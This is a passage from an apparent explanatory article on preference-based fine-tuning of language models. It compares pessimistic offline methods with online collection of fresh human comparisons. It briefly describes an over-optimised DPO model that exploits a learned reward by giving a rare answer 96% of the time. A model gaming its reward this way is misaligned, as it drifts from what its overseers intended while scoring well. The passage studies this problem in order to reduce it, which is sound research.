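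In a gridworld, the method earned 6.9% more reward than DPO. To test the method on a language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Ahmed and colleagues replaced the graph-based bound with a score computed from the model's own probabilities. The model preferred the right answer in 58% of pairs before and after the change.

The language experiments behind χPO, RPO, SPAC and this method use models with 0.5 billion to about 7 billion parameters, which is very small by 2026 standards. The results don't show whether pessimism helps the largest models, whose developers may also tune the KL weight more carefully.

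### Would fresh comparisons help more?

Developers can ask people to judge the current model's answers instead of being cautious about old votes. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this works, citing three papers from 2024 in which online methods reduced over-optimisation. The online method's lead on the sepsis simulator also suggests that this works.

The advantage can be large, as in the four-answer problem. With $n=1{,}000$, only about 0.2% of comparisons between the starting model's answers include a rare answer, and only those help distinguish the two rewards. The over-optimised DPO model gives a rare answer 96% of the time, so almost every comparison of its answers with the starting model's is informative. About 100 of these comparisons would usually reveal the mistake. The learner would need around 50,000 more comparisons between the starting model's own answers to get as many informative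 ones.

Huang et al. and Ji et al. object that collecting new votes in every round is expensive. The developer must also let the model drift before people can correct it, which is acceptable in a summarisation test but not when bad answers do harm. The new answers that SPAC generates don't solve this, because nobody votes on them.

Pessimism can also be combined with new comparisons, and Liu and colleagues suggest extending their method to collect them in rounds. The imitation term may then need the opposite sign. Huang and colleagues note that an online algorithm from 2024 subtracts this term, while the offline version adds it, and that the online algorithm has guarantees for general model classes without the convexity condition. The main experiments for χPO, RPO and SPAC compare them only with other offline methods, so they don't measure how many new comparisons pessimism could replace.
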